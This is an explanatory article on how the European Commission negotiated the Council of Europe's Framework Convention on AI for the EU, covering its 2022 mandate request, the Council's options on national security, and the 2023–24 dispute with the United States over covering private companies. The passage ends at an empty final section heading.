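# The European Commission as EU negotiator of the Council of Europe AI Convention

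## How the treaty began and what the Commission asked for, 2019 to August 2022

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is the first binding international treaty on AI. Its full title continues "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", and countries that join the treaty commit to keeping the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. The Council of Europe adopted it in May 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive branch, negotiated on the EU's behalf, and the EU ratified the Convention in May 2026. During the negotiations, the EU was also writing its own law on AI systems, the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021 and the EU did not adopt until June 2024. This overlap explains much of the Commission's conduct in the treaty talks.

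The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the EU, with 46 member countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. Its best-known work is the European Convention on Human Rights. It is often confused with EU bodies, and its web page *Do not get confused* explains the difference. The European Council is the EU institution in which the leaders of the 27 EU countries set the Union's general direction. The Council of the EU ("the Council" in Brussels usage) is the body in which the 27 governments' ministers decide on laws and treaties. All 27 EU countries are also members of the Council of Europe, so each had its own seat in the AI talks before the Commission asked to speak for them.

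### From a feasibility study to a draft treaty

The Council of Europe took up AI in the mid-2010s. Its Committee of Ministers, where the member governments take decisions, named AI a priority in July 2019 (Hoxtell, 2025, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*). That September it set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework was feasible. CAHAI's study of December 2020 favoured a new binding treaty over a non-binding text or an update of older treaties. In a 2021 consultation with more than 200 participants, most supported a binding instrument, but they disagreed about how strong the monitoring should be and whether the treaty should regulate private companies directly, which governments were still arguing about three years later.

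CAHAI finished its work in December 2021. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) summarises the outcome as a binding instrument with a method for sorting AI systems into low, high and unacceptable risk, a ban on the unacceptable ones, and individual rights such as the right to know that one is dealing with a machine. The three classes look much like those in the Commission's own AI Act proposal of April 2021.

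A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in January 2022 to negotiate the text. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), set a deadline of 15 November 2023 and gave each member state one vote. EU countries held 27 of the 46 votes. The EU itself could send representatives but had no vote, like the observer states (the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See).

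The CAI first met in Rome in April 2022. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), delegates from 26 of the 27 EU governments attended in person or online (Cyprus did not), and officials from EU countries filled seven of the nine places on the CAI's steering bureau. The Commission had one official at the meeting, from its digital department. The committee elected a Swiss ambassador, Thomas Schneider, as chair, unanimously recommended that the instrument be a binding treaty open to countries outside Europe, and told Schneider to draft it.

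On 30 June 2022 the Committee of Ministers instructed the CAI to "proceed speedily" with such a treaty. It wanted the treaty to set out general common principles, and it told the CAI to take account of other international legal frameworks, including "those under development". If EU law counts as international, the AI Act was clearly the largest framework then under development.

Schneider's text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), bears the same date. It is fifteen pages long and much more demanding than "general common principles" might suggest. Article 4 applied it to AI systems from design to decommissioning, whether "public or private actors" were responsible for them, and excluded systems used for national defence. The draft made no such general exception for national security, though Article 8 let countries restrict some individual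 rights on that ground. People affected by AI decisions, whom the draft called "artificial intelligence subjects", would have a right to learn that AI was involved and a right to human review. Developers and users of systems with significant risks would have to take preventive measures and keep records. Countries would have to appoint independent supervisory authorities. Article 14 banned certain practices, and Article 26 allowed no reservations, so a country could not join and exempt itself from particular provisions.

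The draft was a restricted document that the civil liberties group Statewatch later published. Article 4 makes clear that it covered companies as well as the public sector. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* wrongly describes it as proposing rules only for AI in the public sector. The mistake is understandable, because a whole article added duties for public bodies and two of the three bans applied only to public authorities. Coverage of companies was therefore the starting position in June 2022, though the United States and its allies later pressed to make it optional.

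### Why the EU should negotiate

The Commission needs the Council's authorisation to negotiate a treaty for the EU. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the Commission first sends the Council a recommendation. The Council then decides whether to open negotiations, names the negotiator, and may attach negotiating directives, which list the aims for the talks. It may also appoint a committee of national officials whom the negotiator must consult. When the talks end, the Council decides whether to sign the treaty and then whether to conclude it, which is the EU's equivalent of ratification.

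A separate rule determines whether the EU's member states may also join the treaty. Under Article 3(2) TFEU, the EU has exclusive competence to conclude an international agreement where doing so "may affect common rules or alter their scope". A member state may not then conclude the agreement on its own account. This is meant to prevent countries that have agreed to common EU rules from promising something different to outsiders.

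The Commission sent its recommendation, COM(2022) 414, on 18 August 2022, about five weeks before the CAI was due to first discuss the zero draft. Its legal argument has three steps.

The EU's Court of Justice has held that an agreement may affect common rules if EU law already covers the same area "to a large extent", even if the two do not match point for point. The cases the European Commission cited included a very close precedent from 2014, in which the Court sided with the Commission against the Council of the EU over an earlier Council of Europe project, a convention on broadcasters' rights.

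The Commission then listed EU rules already in force. Some covered products and services in which companies use AI, from toys and medical devices to consumer credit. Others protected rights that AI may harm, such as data protection, non-discrimination and fair trial. None of these rules was specifically about AI, so on their own they would have made a fairly weak case that EU law largely covered the field.

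For the rest of its case, the Commission relied on the AI Act, which was still only a proposal in August 2022. It cited another line of case law, under which judging how far EU law covers an area includes considering how that law is likely to develop, as far as this is foreseeable at the time. The AI Act was foreseeable because the Commission had published the proposal sixteen months earlier and the European Parliament and the Council were both working on it. The Commission saw a "very significant overlap" between the proposal and the zero draft in scope, nature and content, and concluded that the EU should negotiate so that the treaty would not undermine the EU's rules.

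The outline of the AI Act proposal shows the overlap. It covered public and private providers and users of AI systems, left out systems for exclusively military purposes, and sorted the rest by risk. It would ban a few practices as unacceptable, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems would have to pass conformity checks before sale or use. For a third group, including chatbots and deepfakes, people would have a right to be told what they were dealing with. All other systems would face no new duties.

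The recommendation did not compare the zero draft with the AI Act proposal article by article, though that would have made the Commission's case more vivid. For example, the zero draft would have banned public authorities from using biometrics to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices. The AI Act proposal, as the Commission summarised it, treated emotion recognition as a matter of transparency, requiring that people be informed. It would also stop member states from adding their own restrictions unless the Act expressly allowed them. An EU country that ratified the zero draft by itself might therefore have committed to a ban that EU law did not permit it to enact, which is the kind of conflict exclusive competence exists to prevent.

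The argument for exclusive competence was weaker where the treaty went beyond EU law. The Convention was to cover human rights, democracy and the rule of law in general, while the AI Act was a law for the single market. Overlap with EU law could not give the EU competence over subjects that only the treaty covered, above all national security. The Commission invoked the rule on exclusive competence but concluded only that the Union "should have a competence to negotiate". Its draft decision still asked for authority to negotiate the whole treaty. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), a compromise text from October 2022, confined the mandate to matters of exclusive EU competence.

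### The 24 directives

The European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022) lists, in four groups, the 24 aims that the Commission wanted the Council to set for it.

Directives 1 to 4 concern how the talks should run. The negotiation should be "open, inclusive and transparent" (directive 1) and allow "meaningful participation for all relevant stakeholders" (directive 2), including civil society, companies, academics and standards bodies. The other two ask for equal consideration of every party's input and a realistic work programme. These were commitments, and the Commission would have to decide how hard to defend them when other governments wanted to negotiate behind closed doors.

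The general aims, directives 5 to 10, mostly concern the treaty's compatibility with EU law, older Council of Europe treaties and the EU's trade commitments. Under directive 6, the treaty should be "compatible with the proposed artificial intelligence act", while allowing for "future developments in the legislative process". Only directive 7 describes the treaty's purpose, and it lists a high level of human rights protection alongside innovation, legal certainty and the benefits of AI.

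Directives 11 to 21, on substance, make up nearly half the list. Directive 12 repeats the demand about the AI Act in the stricter words "fully compatible". Directive 14 calls for a risk-based treaty with "proportionate, effective and clear rules applicable to public and private entities" and no unnecessary burdens on them. On enforcement, directive 17 calls for "appropriate ex ante and ex post compliance and control mechanisms", meaning checks before and after a system comes into use, and directive 21 for "effective supervision by competent authorities". Other directives call for room to test AI systems under supervision, support for small firms, and regard for the interests of police and courts. Directive 13 would let any country protect people more than the treaty required.

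The last three directives cover how the treaty would apply and who could join it. Directive 22 calls for a disconnection clause, which would allow EU members "in their mutual relations, to continue to apply EU law" in place of the treaty's rules. For example, the AI Act would govern France's obligations to Germany, while the Convention would govern its obligations to Canada or Japan. Directive 23 covers standard final provisions such as dispute settlement and entry into force. Directive 24 calls for a treaty that "allows for the European Union to become a party to it".

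The zero draft already contained much of this. It covered companies, required independent supervisors, let countries go further than its rules, had a disconnection clause and opened the treaty to the EU. The only notable difference in the disconnection clause was that the zero draft required EU members to respect the treaty's object and purpose even among themselves, a condition directive 22 left out. On these points the Commission was asking for a mandate to keep provisions already in the draft, and the risk was that other countries would remove them.

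In *Opinion 20/2022 on the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent EU authority that the Commission had to consult, pointed out that the Commission mentioned unacceptable risks in its explanation but proposed no negotiating directive on prohibiting them. The EDPS supported opening negotiations but objected to the order of priorities. Both the general aims and the directives on substance begin with compatibility with single market law, an approach the EDPS called "market-centric" and ill-suited to a human rights body. It wanted the treaty to complement the AI Act by giving affected people rights that the proposal lacked.

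The criticism is a fair reading of the list. Of the 24 directives, five (5, 6, 11, 12 and 22) protect EU law from the treaty, and none requires the Commission to seek a specific right for people subject to AI decisions. But a negotiator that expected the EU to have its own full AI law had less reason to seek new rights in the treaty than to keep the treaty from interfering with that law.

### Matching a treaty to an unfinished law

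Directives 6 and 12 tied the treaty to the AI Act, which was not yet final. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) said that work on the treaty had started while the EU law was "still a moving target". The phrase about future developments reflected this problem but could not solve it, since the CAI had a deadline of November 2023 and nobody knew when the AI Act would be ready.

Individual remedies show the difficulty. The zero draft gave people affected by AI a right to human review of certain decisions. The AI Act proposal did not mention such people, an omission that the EU's data protection authorities had called a "blind spot". In April 2022 the Parliament's lead members on the file proposed adding a right to complain and a right to go to court. Whether the zero draft's safeguards were compatible with the AI Act therefore depended on the version of the Act, and on a vote that had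 not yet taken place. The Commission risked binding the EU's legislators before they had decided if it accepted strong rights in Strasbourg, and holding out for a position that Parliament was about to abandon if it resisted them.

A disconnection clause would ease the problem among EU members, because they would apply EU law to one another in whatever form it finally took. It would not change obligations towards other parties, and the EU wanted to be a party itself. Only finishing the AI Act first would solve the problem completely. Civil society groups expected this delay and objected to it. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI* urged the EU not to hold up the treaty for the Act, because the two had different purposes and should "complement rather than copy-paste each other".

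In August 2022, before it had its mandate, the Commission wrote to the EU's member governments and told them not to engage further in the negotiations, according to a Euractiv report that Statewatch quotes.

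## What the Council authorised and why the talks paused, September 2022 to early 2023

The CAI first discussed the zero draft at its second plenary, from 21 to 23 September 2022. The Commission still had no mandate, because national officials in the Council's working party on telecommunications had taken up its request only two weeks earlier. At the plenary it issued a statement that the other participants had not expected. The Commission wanted more time to align the zero draft with the AI Act, according to Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022), a commentary from a digital rights group that followed the talks. Until the Council gave the Commission a mandate, EU governments could not negotiate individually. They held most of the committee's votes, so there was little point in continuing without them. The CAI moved its next plenary from November to 11–13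 January 2023.

The September meeting continued. The Council of Europe recorded a preliminary reading of the preamble and first four chapters, but left the EU's statement out of its list of decisions.

The fullest description of what the EU asked for comes from its critics. Eight organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, signed a protest that CAIDP's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Treaty on AI* (2022) dates to October. They said the EU wanted the committee to start with less important provisions such as the preamble, change how it consulted outsiders, and "align" its work with the EU's. The signatories replied that CAHAI had already dealt with many of the hard questions, with the support of EU governments, so the committee should go through the draft in order. They feared most that the Commission would not be able to negotiate until the EU had finished the AI Act. That would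 have held up 19 countries outside the EU, to which the Act would not apply.

That fear did not come true, though it was reasonable in October 2022, when nobody outside Brussels knew how long the mandate would take. The signatories' objection to alignment was weaker. They contrasted the EU's risk-based law with a rights-based treaty, but the zero draft also had special measures for "unacceptable" and "significant" risks.

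### What the governments wanted

The Dutch government opposed giving the Commission authority to negotiate the whole treaty. In *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, Foreign Minister Hoekstra (2022) told parliament on 14 October that the Commission should negotiate the parts that overlapped with the AI Act, since EU countries might otherwise take on conflicting obligations. Other parts, such as those on democracy, law enforcement and national security, might lie outside the EU's exclusive competence, and the Netherlands wanted to negotiate those itself. It also wanted a mixed agreement, which both the EU and its member states would join.

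Some of the Dutch reasons were practical. A Commission with a full mandate might leave no room in Strasbourg to discuss anything the AI Act did not cover. The zero draft would have given citizens more ways to enforce their rights, and the Netherlands could no longer look for allies on such points. Countries outside the EU might also lose interest in a treaty that merely wrote EU decisions into international law.

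Hoekstra also questioned the Commission's legal case. The Commission had negotiated for the EU once before while the EU's own law was unfinished, when the Council of Europe revised its data protection convention. But the EU already had privacy rules then, whereas it had no AI law in 2022.

According to Hoekstra, several other governments found the legal case poorly supported, although the Council's own legal service apparently agreed with the Commission that the competence was exclusive. Denmark's justice ministry was less concerned and expected general support for a mandate (Justitsministeriet, 2022). But it also reported that the working party had concentrated on the division of powers and on making clear that national security belonged to the member states alone.

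### Options A and B

The Czech Republic held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU and had to find a compromise. On 7 October the Council circulated two Czech drafts, Option A and Option B. Both confined the Commission to matters of exclusive EU competence and named Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the single market, as the substantive legal basis. They also added six procedural directives to the Commission's 24. The working party would meet before each negotiating session to give guidance, and the Commission would report back afterwards, including in writing.

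The two drafts differed on national security. Option A left it within the treaty's possible scope but reserved it to the member states as their "sole responsibility", so their governments would negotiate that part themselves. Under Option B, the Commission would seek a treaty with the same scope as the AI Act. The Presidency reasoned that this would keep national security out of the treaty because the Act excluded it. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had expressly excluded only military systems, so the Presidency was probably thinking of the wider exclusion that governments wanted to add.

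The choice also affected who could join the treaty. The EU could not take on national security commitments alone, so including them favoured a mixed agreement. The case for an EU-only agreement would be much stronger if the treaty covered only what the AI Act covered. Option A therefore acknowledged that the negotiations might fall partly within national competence, while Option B only required the governments to support the Commission.

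Neither draft promised much on this point to people affected by AI. Option B would have excluded intelligence services' use of AI from both the treaty and the Act. Option A kept the subject open but left it to governments that were anxious to protect their freedom of action.

### The decision of 21 November

The working party agreed a final text on 27 October, according to the Council of the EU's adoption note, *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). The Council adopted the text on 21 November, just over three months after the Commission's request. *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) follows Option A on both national security and shared competence.

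| | Commission's request, August | Option A, October | Option B, October | Decision, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to negotiate | Whole treaty | Exclusive EU competence only | Exclusive EU competence only | Exclusive EU competence only |
| Substantive legal basis | None | Article 114 | Article 114 | Article 114 |
| National security | Not reserved | Reserved to member states | Outside the treaty | Reserved to member states |
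| Matters partly of national competence | Not mentioned | Close cooperation | Not mentioned | Close cooperation |

In Recital 10, the Council repeated that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", which kept the Commission from negotiating on it. The Council added that governments protecting their security may not make EU law inapplicable or exempt themselves from it, which kept them from citing security to avoid rules they had already accepted. The governments later took most national security matters out of the treaty, so the outcome was closer to Option B than the mandate was.

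In recital 9 the Council also protected each member state's right to take part in the talks and to decide later whether to sign or ratify. Although the Dutch had asked for a clear division, the decision does not list which parts of the treaty fell within exclusive competence. Each side could therefore keep its own view of which parts did, and the disagreement returned in 2024 over who should sign.

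### The Commission's objections

The Commission set out its disagreement in a written statement before the vote. The Council of the EU circulated the statement on 16 November as an addendum to the adoption note.

It called the reference to Article 114 "legally incorrect". It argued that a decision to open negotiations requires only that the EU has some power to act, and does not determine which one. The Council could not control what other countries would put into the treaty, so nobody could know the right legal basis until the text was finished. The Dutch government wanted a substantive basis in the decision but accepted much of this reasoning, because it expected the EU to reassess the question before signing, once the text was final. The dispute therefore had limited practical effect during the talks.

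The limit to exclusive competence mattered more. The Commission thought the mandate should also cover shared competences, in which both the EU and its member states may act, because a negotiator without authority over such matters would be less effective if they came up in Strasbourg. But it added that, judging by the zero draft, "the entire convention may fall within exclusive Union competence". If so, the limit would remove almost nothing from the mandate. The Commission also disputed the new passage about matters of partly national competence, for the same reason.

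This claim was questionable, since the zero draft had no general exclusion for national security. The Commission's stronger argument was that the treaty could still change during negotiations, and that a narrow mandate might then prove awkward.

The Commission's remaining objection concerned the negotiating directives. Under the decision, these "may be revised and further developed", but the Council did not specify who had to propose the changes. The Commission maintained that its right of initiative applied, so the Council could not change the directives without a Commission proposal. Otherwise, the governments in the Council could have tightened the Commission's instructions midway through the talks.

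The Commission did not try to block the decision, but said that it would negotiate in line with the principles it had just set out and reserved all its rights. In effect, it accepted the mandate and announced that it would interpret the text broadly.

### The unpublished directives and the data protection advice

The final directives do not appear to be public. The Council of the EU put them in an addendum that was left out of the published decision. Six months earlier, it had made its directives for a UN cybercrime treaty public by attaching them to *Council Decision (EU) 2022/895* (2022). For the AI treaty, the two October drafts are the latest available text. They show the direction of the changes, but not whether the final directives required the Commission to seek the same scope as the AI Act, which was the main difference between the drafts' lists of aims.

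The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the governments followed the advice of the European Data Protection Supervisor. The EDPS's *Opinion 20/2022* (2022) is dated 13 October, the day the working party was due to discuss the Czech drafts. It makes four main recommendations:

- The general aims should give more prominence to safeguards and rights for people subject to AI systems.
- A separate directive should require the treaty to comply with EU data protection law.
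- The Commission should seek a ban on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks.
- The treaty should promote data protection "by design and by default" throughout an AI system's life, so that developers build the safeguards in from the start.

The EDPS wanted bans that went well beyond the AI Act proposal. It would prohibit social scoring by companies as well as public authorities, any automated recognition of people's features in public places, and police systems that predict whether someone will offend. Emotion recognition would be lawful only for narrow purposes such as health and research. Outside bodies would check high-risk systems before use, replacing self-assessment by developers, and supervisors would have access to source code.

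The Czech drafts had already moved slightly towards the EDPS's emphasis on rights. They put respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law at the start of directive 7, which covered the treaty's purpose, and they based the treaty on Council of Europe standards. They contained no directive on bans. In the decision, the Council noted that the EDPS had delivered an opinion but did not discuss its content.

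### Was the delay deliberate?

Commission officials "purposefully slowed" the talks until they had their mandate and guidelines, according to two interviews Hoxtell conducted for the ENSURED research project. The stated reason was that the AI Act was at a critical stage. Euractiv similarly reported that the Commission had "managed to buy some time".

The EU's public account had a quite different tone. After the January plenary, its diplomatic service, the EEAS, published *EU participates actively in Council of Europe negotiations* (2023), which describes good progress and strong EU support but does not mention the postponement. The European Commission's *Negotiations for an international convention on AI proceed* (2023), a post on its platform, explains why the EU cared so much about consistency between the treaty and the AI Act. If the EU joined the treaty, it expected to carry out its obligations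 through the Act, so a mismatch could have forced it to reopen a law it had only just passed.

Some pause was hard to avoid, because the Commission could not speak for the EU without a mandate and, if it was right about exclusive competence, the governments could not negotiate those matters either. It had also asked for one fairly promptly, seven weeks after the Committee of Ministers ordered a binding treaty. But the letter telling governments not to engage and the proposal to begin with the preamble suggest that the Commission was doing more than waiting for a mandate. The interviewees' account is credible and fits the Commission's stated concern for alignment, which gave officials a good reason to want the delay.

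The next plenary slipped by seven weeks, from 23–25 November, the date given in the Commission's August request (reproduced by EU Monitor), to January. Substantive negotiations were delayed for longer. In January the committee dealt with working methods and held a first discussion of the final provisions. In February it discussed the preamble, the final clauses and the follow-up mechanism, and left further examination of the zero draft to a meeting on 19–21 April. This was close to the order the EU had suggested in September. Hoxtell dates the start of serious negotiations to spring 2023.

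The EU was still worried about the timetable after it received its mandate. At the January plenary, its representatives repeatedly said that the timetable was ambitious and that the committee might miss its deadline, according to *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by ICC, a business organisation that attended. ICC noted that the treaty might then come after the AI Act. That would suit the EU, which could negotiate the treaty's last and hardest points after finishing its own law.

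The committee also agreed in January to keep its method for assessing AI risks outside the treaty and to discuss it last. Companies had worried that a compulsory method would conflict with the AI Act. The EDPS had wanted the treaty to include a method for assessing risks to human rights, with clear and objective criteria.

The Commission had promised an open process, and at the same meeting countries discussed whether civil society and companies could sit in the group drafting the treaty. In September the United States had proposed limiting the group to potential parties to the treaty. The official record listed this as agreed, but ICC reported that the committee had never formally approved it. In January, Slovenia and Austria, both EU members, spoke about the value of outside expertise, and a reversal seemed possible. The EU and the United Kingdom then suggested keeping the restriction,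 and the other countries agreed. Outsiders would receive draft sections before each plenary and could comment in writing.

That position is hard to reconcile with the first two directives the Commission had drafted for itself, on transparency and "meaningful participation". The Commission kept closer to its aims on supervision. At the February plenary, the EU supported the zero draft's provisions for regular meetings of the treaty's parties to oversee its application and for supervisory authorities in each country.

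## The dispute over private companies and national security, 2023 to May 2024

From early 2023, governments settled the treaty's hardest questions in a drafting group that only potential parties could attend. Hoxtell found that the companies and civil society groups observing the talks could not ask their members for comments on the group's documents, because these were confidential. Officials told Hoxtell that closed sessions were quicker and allowed franker discussion, because countries' positions had been leaking. Euractiv, however, reported in June 2023 that the sessions were closed because governments did not want the public to know their positions, especially as the United States had been trying to narrow the treaty's scope from the start.

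Four of the excluded organisations protested in January 2023, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, members of the US Congress also urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to support an open process, but the sessions stayed closed.

Much of the evidence about the bargaining comes from leaked proposals that Euractiv saw and from Hoxtell's anonymous interviewees. The published drafts and the final text are more reliable.

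### The American proposal

At a plenary around the start of June 2023, the United States proposed an opt-in model in a text seen by Euractiv. The treaty would bind only public bodies, and each country could declare, when it joined or later, how much further it wanted to go. The United Kingdom, Canada and Israel supported the American effort to leave companies out, and by January 2024 Japan did too. Of these five countries, only the United Kingdom belonged to the Council of Europe and had a vote. The others had influence because the treaty would matter much less without their signatures, especially the American one.

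US negotiators had little domestic law to build on. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. According to Hoxtell, the negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules on government use of AI, including use by contractors, but not on the private sector in general. They still wanted a treaty, because the administration hoped that democracies would agree on how governments should use AI, partly to set themselves apart from China.

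That explains why Washington wanted companies left out, but not why it insisted on an opt-in when an exemption would have protected American companies equally well. To use an exemption, the government would have had to claim it openly in a human rights treaty, and both Euractiv and Hoxtell mention the embarrassment this would have caused.

American industry supported the government's position. On 24 January 2024, three trade associations wrote to Blinken opposing any binding standards for private companies. In SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), they argued that elected American lawmakers should decide, that more than 170 AI bills were already before state legislatures, and that a treaty might conflict with the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House. They also feared discrimination, since five of the six "gatekeeper" companies the EU had designated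 under its Digital Markets Act were American.

The argument about discrimination confuses the EU with the Council of Europe, which had no part in the Digital Markets Act. The United States would also have handed over regulatory authority only if it chose to ratify the convention. The American position predated the letter by at least seven months, so the letter cannot have created it, but it shows the opposition the administration would have faced at home if it had given way.

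### The Commission's offer and the January deadlock

The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December contained three options for the treaty's scope. Option A applied the whole treaty to public and private AI. Option B applied it fully to public authorities and those acting for them, and required countries to take "appropriate steps" on private companies. Option C covered both sectors but let countries address private risks "progressively". The draft does not show which governments backed which option. All three went further than the American proposal of June, because each gave every country some obligation concerning companies.

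In early January 2024 the Commission was preparing to oppose the American plan, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*, which summarises press reporting. The Commission believed that leaving companies out by default would weaken human rights protection in the private sector and conflict with international law. Its officials also told Hoxtell that the treaty had to make clear that companies as well as public authorities have responsibilities. Covering both would match the AI Act.

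At the plenary of 23–26 January, the Commission offered a compromise, the opt-out model, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a country chose to exempt them. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* adds that the exemption would have applied only to certain obligations and only for a limited time. The American group did not accept it. Its members threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), and the meeting ended in deadlock. Finding a solution before the last plenary in March was now largely up to the EU and the United States.

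Not all EU governments firmly backed the Commission. Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania preferred a treaty that many countries would join to a more ambitious one with few members, according to Hoxtell and the National Law Review. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty* reports that all of these except Romania, which it does not mention, supported the limited scope. That is a stronger claim, since a government could want the United States in the treaty and still prefer an opt-out. Hoxtell relies on press articles and an anonymous interview, and the other two give no source for the list. It is reasonably safe to conclude that France and Germany did not want to lose the United States over this point, but not that they wanted companies left out. None of the three sources gives the positions of the other 19 governments.

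### National security

On national security, the United States wanted a wider treaty than the EU did. US officials argued that the treaty should cover governments' use of AI in this area. They reasoned that any country might one day apply to join, and that a government that abused human rights, such as China's, would find it harder to join if the treaty applied to its security services. They also thought that democracies should not set a precedent by exempting national security. This account comes from Hoxtell's anonymous interviews.

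The EU's position followed from the AI Act, in which the member states succeeded in adding national security to the exclusion of military uses. Hoxtell writes that once this was settled, the Commission's position in Strasbourg also became clear, and the United States eventually accepted that the EU and other countries would not change their position.

The Commission therefore had two reasons to keep national security out of the treaty. Its mandate gave it no authority to negotiate on the subject, and a treaty that covered it would have gone beyond the AI Act, through which the EU expected to carry out its obligations. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* linked the exemptions in the January draft directly to the wish to align the treaty with the Act, and described them as much broader than those in the Act.

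According to the National Law Review, the Commission also wanted to exclude law enforcement from the treaty. The final text has no such exclusion, and under the drafters' commentary, ordinary police work stays within the treaty unless national security is at stake.

### The compromise of March 2024

According to *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), the draft sent out before the final plenary contained new opt-out options. One let a country exempt companies only under strict conditions and still required it to address the risks they posed. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, attended several plenaries for the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians, and would have accepted that option. Instead, the drafting group produced a different clause at the very end, and the plenary had no time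 to discuss it properly.

The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), which was part of the EU delegation, says the plenary that approved the text took place on 13–14 March. The European Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March.

Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) has separate rules for the public and private sectors. Each country "shall apply" the treaty to AI used by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main obligations (Chapters II to VI) to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

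The treaty's full obligations apply to companies only where a government chooses to apply them. In that respect, Hoxtell and the National Law Review are both right to conclude that the opt-in model won. But the adopted clause differs from the American proposal of June 2023, under which a government that did nothing would have had no duties concerning companies. It is closer to Option B of the December draft, with the addition of a compulsory declaration, which Hoxtell credits the Commission with securing. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, countries must also report on what they have done about private actors.

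The same article excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A country "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding that" the activities comply with international law. Three of the four December options were stricter. They exempted these activities only "if" the activities complied with international law, and they referred to "essential" security interests. The final text omits "essential".

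The rest of the treaty is general. Article 16 requires countries to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with stricter measures for more serious risks. These include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Article 26 requires each country to have at least one independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. A Conference of the Parties can make recommendations and consider amendments, but an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it.

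The EU also got the provisions it needed for itself. Article 30 opens the treaty to the EU by name. Article 27 contains the disconnection clause, which does not affect the treaty's object and purpose or its full application with other parties. The clause also covers non-EU countries to the extent that EU rules bind them.

### A hiring tool under the three models

AlgorithmWatch named the selection of job applicants as a use of AI that can violate people's rights. Suppose a private employer in a non-EU country that has joined the treaty uses an AI system to rank applications, and the system marks women down.

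Under the opt-in model, the treaty would cover an applicant rejected by a company's AI system only if her government had chosen to extend it to companies. If she had applied to a ministry that used the same system, or paid a contractor to run it, the treaty would apply regardless of that choice.

Under the opt-out model, the government would have to apply the treaty to the employer unless it had formally exempted companies. Under the Commission's version of the exemption, some obligations would still apply, and the rest would apply once the exemption expired.

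Under the adopted clause, the result depends on the government's declaration. Norway has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. A country that does so must have rules requiring employers to document systems that could significantly affect human rights and, where appropriate, to give applicants enough information to contest a decision. The applicant must also be able to complain to an authority. Another government might declare that its existing employment discrimination law is an appropriate measure. The applicant could then sue under that law if she suspected discrimination, but she might never learn that software had ranked her.

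In all three cases she would depend on national law, because the treaty places its duties on governments rather than directly on employers. The choice of model would make little difference to an applicant in France or Germany, because the AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and regulates private employers that use them.

### How firmly did the Commission defend private-sector coverage?

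Press reports from January 2024 portray the Commission as defending the treaty's coverage of the private sector. Hoxtell's account is more mixed. Hoxtell writes that EU officials strongly supported the opt-out, but also lists the Commission among those who thought broad participation mattered more than an ambitious text. Officials knew that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the EU's obligations under the treaty, and European negotiators accepted a more flexible text to make the treaty more global.

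Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. The January reports describe the Commission's intentions before a negotiation, when it had good reason to sound firm. Hoxtell's interviewees spoke afterwards, when it was convenient to present a concession as a choice.

The sequence of events helps to decide between them. If the Commission had cared only about membership, it could have accepted the opt-in when the United States proposed it in June 2023. Instead it resisted for months and let a plenary end in deadlock with the deadline approaching. But by the end of January 2024 it had already moved from full coverage to an opt-out, and in March it accepted a clause that made full coverage voluntary.

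The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies, but getting the United States to join was a higher priority. It could concede on companies because the AI Act would regulate them in the EU regardless of the treaty. The concession mainly affected people in countries without such a law.

### Criticism of the text and the negotiators' replies

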